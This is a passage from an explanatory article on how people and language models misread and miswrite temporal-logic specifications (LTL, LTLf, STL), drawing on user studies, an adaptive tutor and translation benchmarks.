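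Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them. Expertise helped in the 2022 study, but the researchers who took part still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The questions and conditions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, the symposium participants did worse than the students on LTLf, but many of them answered in a 15-minute slot, while the students had recently had lectures and exercises on the subject.

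The two studies sort the mistakes into a catalogue. These are typical examples:

| Intended meaning | Formula written | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| once x happens, y holds for ever | G(x → y) | y holds whenever x does, but may stop afterwards |
| red is on exactly once | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | red is on at least once and eventually stays off |
| red is never on for three steps in a row | G ¬(X X X red) | red is off from the fourth step onwards |
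| x holds until y, and z happens at that point or later | (x U y) ∧ F z | as intended, except that z may happen only before y |
| red stays on until it goes off | (G red) U ¬red | red is off at the first step |

A correct formula for "exactly once" is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which keeps red off both before and after its only appearance. The shorter formula in the table allows red to appear any number of times before its last appearance. In the 2024 study, 14 people, including some from the symposium, left out this kind of restriction on the start of a run.

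The last formula in the table is satisfiable, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. Any run that starts with red off satisfies it, because "until" requires nothing of its left side if its right side already holds.

Readers also misunderstood "until". About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, believed that x U y allows x to hold forever without y ever happening. Someone who believes this would think a robot that sits still forever satisfies ¬ledge U charger ("stay off the ledge until you reach the charger"). Others thought x has to stop when y begins, which the formula does not require.

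Some disagreements came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it switches from off to on, and Greenman and colleagues counted formulas for the unintended reading separately. A tool's syntax can also cause errors. In Electrum, which adds LTL to the modelling tool Alloy, "after" was the operator for "in the next state" and a space between two terms meant "and". Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", which the tool accepted but which did not mean what they intended. Alloy's board agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

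### Missing operators and runs that end

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the catalogue into a website that teaches LTL. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% wrong. The program produces wrong options by applying known misconceptions to the correct formula. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is G(engine → F headlight), and the wrong options can include:

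- engine → F headlight, which drops "always";
- G(engine → headlight), which drops "eventually";
- F(engine → headlight), which replaces "always" with "eventually".

Confusion about whether "always" applies accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. At the collection desk, an engineer who drops the G ("always") from G(request → F served) gets request → F served, which applies only to a request at the first step. A robot could ignore every later customer and still satisfy the formula. A single moment without a request satisfies F(request → served). The tutor can't measure how common other errors are, because it offers only errors already in the catalogue.

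Formulas can also change meaning when runs are finite. Over an infinite run, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) means that once red comes on, it blinks forever. In LTLf, the same formula forbids red altogether, because each red step requires another one two steps later and a finite run must end. Seven answers in the 2024 study missed this, including one that only required a run of at least three steps. An agent trained on the LTLf formula would have to learn never to turn the red light on, even if the designer wanted it to blink.

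### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Engineers also have to decide whether a specification rules out everything they don't want. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), which applies temporal operators to measured quantities over set periods. For example, G[0,10](x < 3) means that x stays below 3 from time 0 to time 10.

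The 62 participants saw a grid on which a robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by stationary opponents. For each of 30 specifications, they chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of all the specifications were valid, meaning every plan that satisfied them won, so someone who always chose the first answer would have scored about 50%.

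Participants were right more often than not about valid specifications, but wrong more often than not when a specification allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. To illustrate with a simpler formula than those in the experiment, suppose the robot starts at home and has to satisfy

F[0,20] flag ∧ F[0,20] home

A plan that fetches the flag and returns satisfies this formula, but so does a plan that goes to the flag and stays there, because the robot was already home at time 0.

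A reader could make the same mistake with G(request → F served) by imagining only a robot that serves its customers and overlooking the one that blocks the door.

In a study by Siu and colleagues, familiarity with formal methods helped participants only a little (its correlation with their score was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The researchers presented specifications as formulas, English text or decision trees. People preferred the text but did not do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that describe temporal specifications as interpretable by humans and found that none had tested this on people other than its authors.

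Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. Their robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without moving next to an opponent, and the opponents again stood still. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications. Some had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program also checked that each plan satisfied the specification.

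| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, plans not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, plans checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. The overall average of 65% is also not clear evidence of progress since the earlier experiment, because guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up. Neither familiarity with formal methods nor whether the specification was valid had a significant effect this time, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on the set-up.

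When nobody checked the plans that participants drew, 34% of the plans violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But even three winning plans that satisfy a specification cannot prove that a fourth won't lose. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants who wrongly called it "valid" were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it than participants who answered correctly. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

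Both games are artificial, and most participants were not engineers. But the researchers defined exactly what counted as winning, whereas real users often have only a vague idea of what they want.

Splitting a long formula into levels may make it easier to read. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a user study in which people with a science or engineering background understood such formulas faster and more accurately than standard LTLf. The study excluded participants with low accuracy, so the result may not hold for people who need the most help reading formulas.

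### Language models as translators

People find writing formulas harder than reading them, so researchers have long tried to translate English into formulas automatically. The 2025 survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* describes early programs that parsed English sentences, later neural networks trained on sentences that people had paired with formulas, and recent systems based on large language models.

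Language models also omit operators that the English only implies. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives two examples from GPT-4o. In one, the model's formula requires an output immediately when the system enters a mode, although the requirement does not. In the other, the model translates "unless" in a requirement about two navigation units as a simple "not" and leaves out the "until".

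Even a simple requirement such as "average the two sensors unless one fails" can be formalized in two ways that differ if a failed sensor recovers. G(¬failed → average) requires the system to start averaging again, while average W failed, with the weak "until", requires averaging only up to the first failure. Replacing W with U would introduce an error, because the formula would then require a sensor to fail eventually.

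Accuracy figures for such systems depend on how researchers decide whether a translation is correct. A program can check whether two LTL formulas are equivalent if they use the same basic statements. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with a harder case. Its formulas describe what groups of agents can bring about, and a correct translation may use different names from the reference. The paper counts a translation as correct if it matches the reference exactly or if another language model judges that it has the same meaning, so that model's mistakes affect the reported accuracy.

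A small test also leaves a model's error rate uncertain. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several models on 15 requirements, each with a reference formula written by hand. Even a model that translated all 15 correctly could have a true error rate as high as 18% on similar requirements, at 95% confidence.

In the same test, the models also had to explain their formulas in English. A customer who cannot read LTL could compare the explanation with the original requirement, but the explanation may match the requirement when the formula does not. For example, a model could write request → F served, which only covers a request at the first step, and explain it as "every request is eventually served". Somebody still has to check the formula, and the STL experiments suggest people are poor at this.

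Hurley and colleagues propose that programs could show users edge cases, which are runs that satisfy the specification but might violate the user's intent. For the formula above, a program could show a run in which a customer arrives at the second step and nobody ever serves them. The user would then only have to say whether that run is acceptable.

### Probabilities

None of these studies includes random transitions or probability thresholds, so their evidence is only about the logic. They don't show how people interpret probabilistic requirements, such as whether readers notice that "served with probability 0.98" can apply to each request or to all of them together. Researchers could also test how many people expect the two ledges compared earlier to count as equally bad under G ¬ledge.
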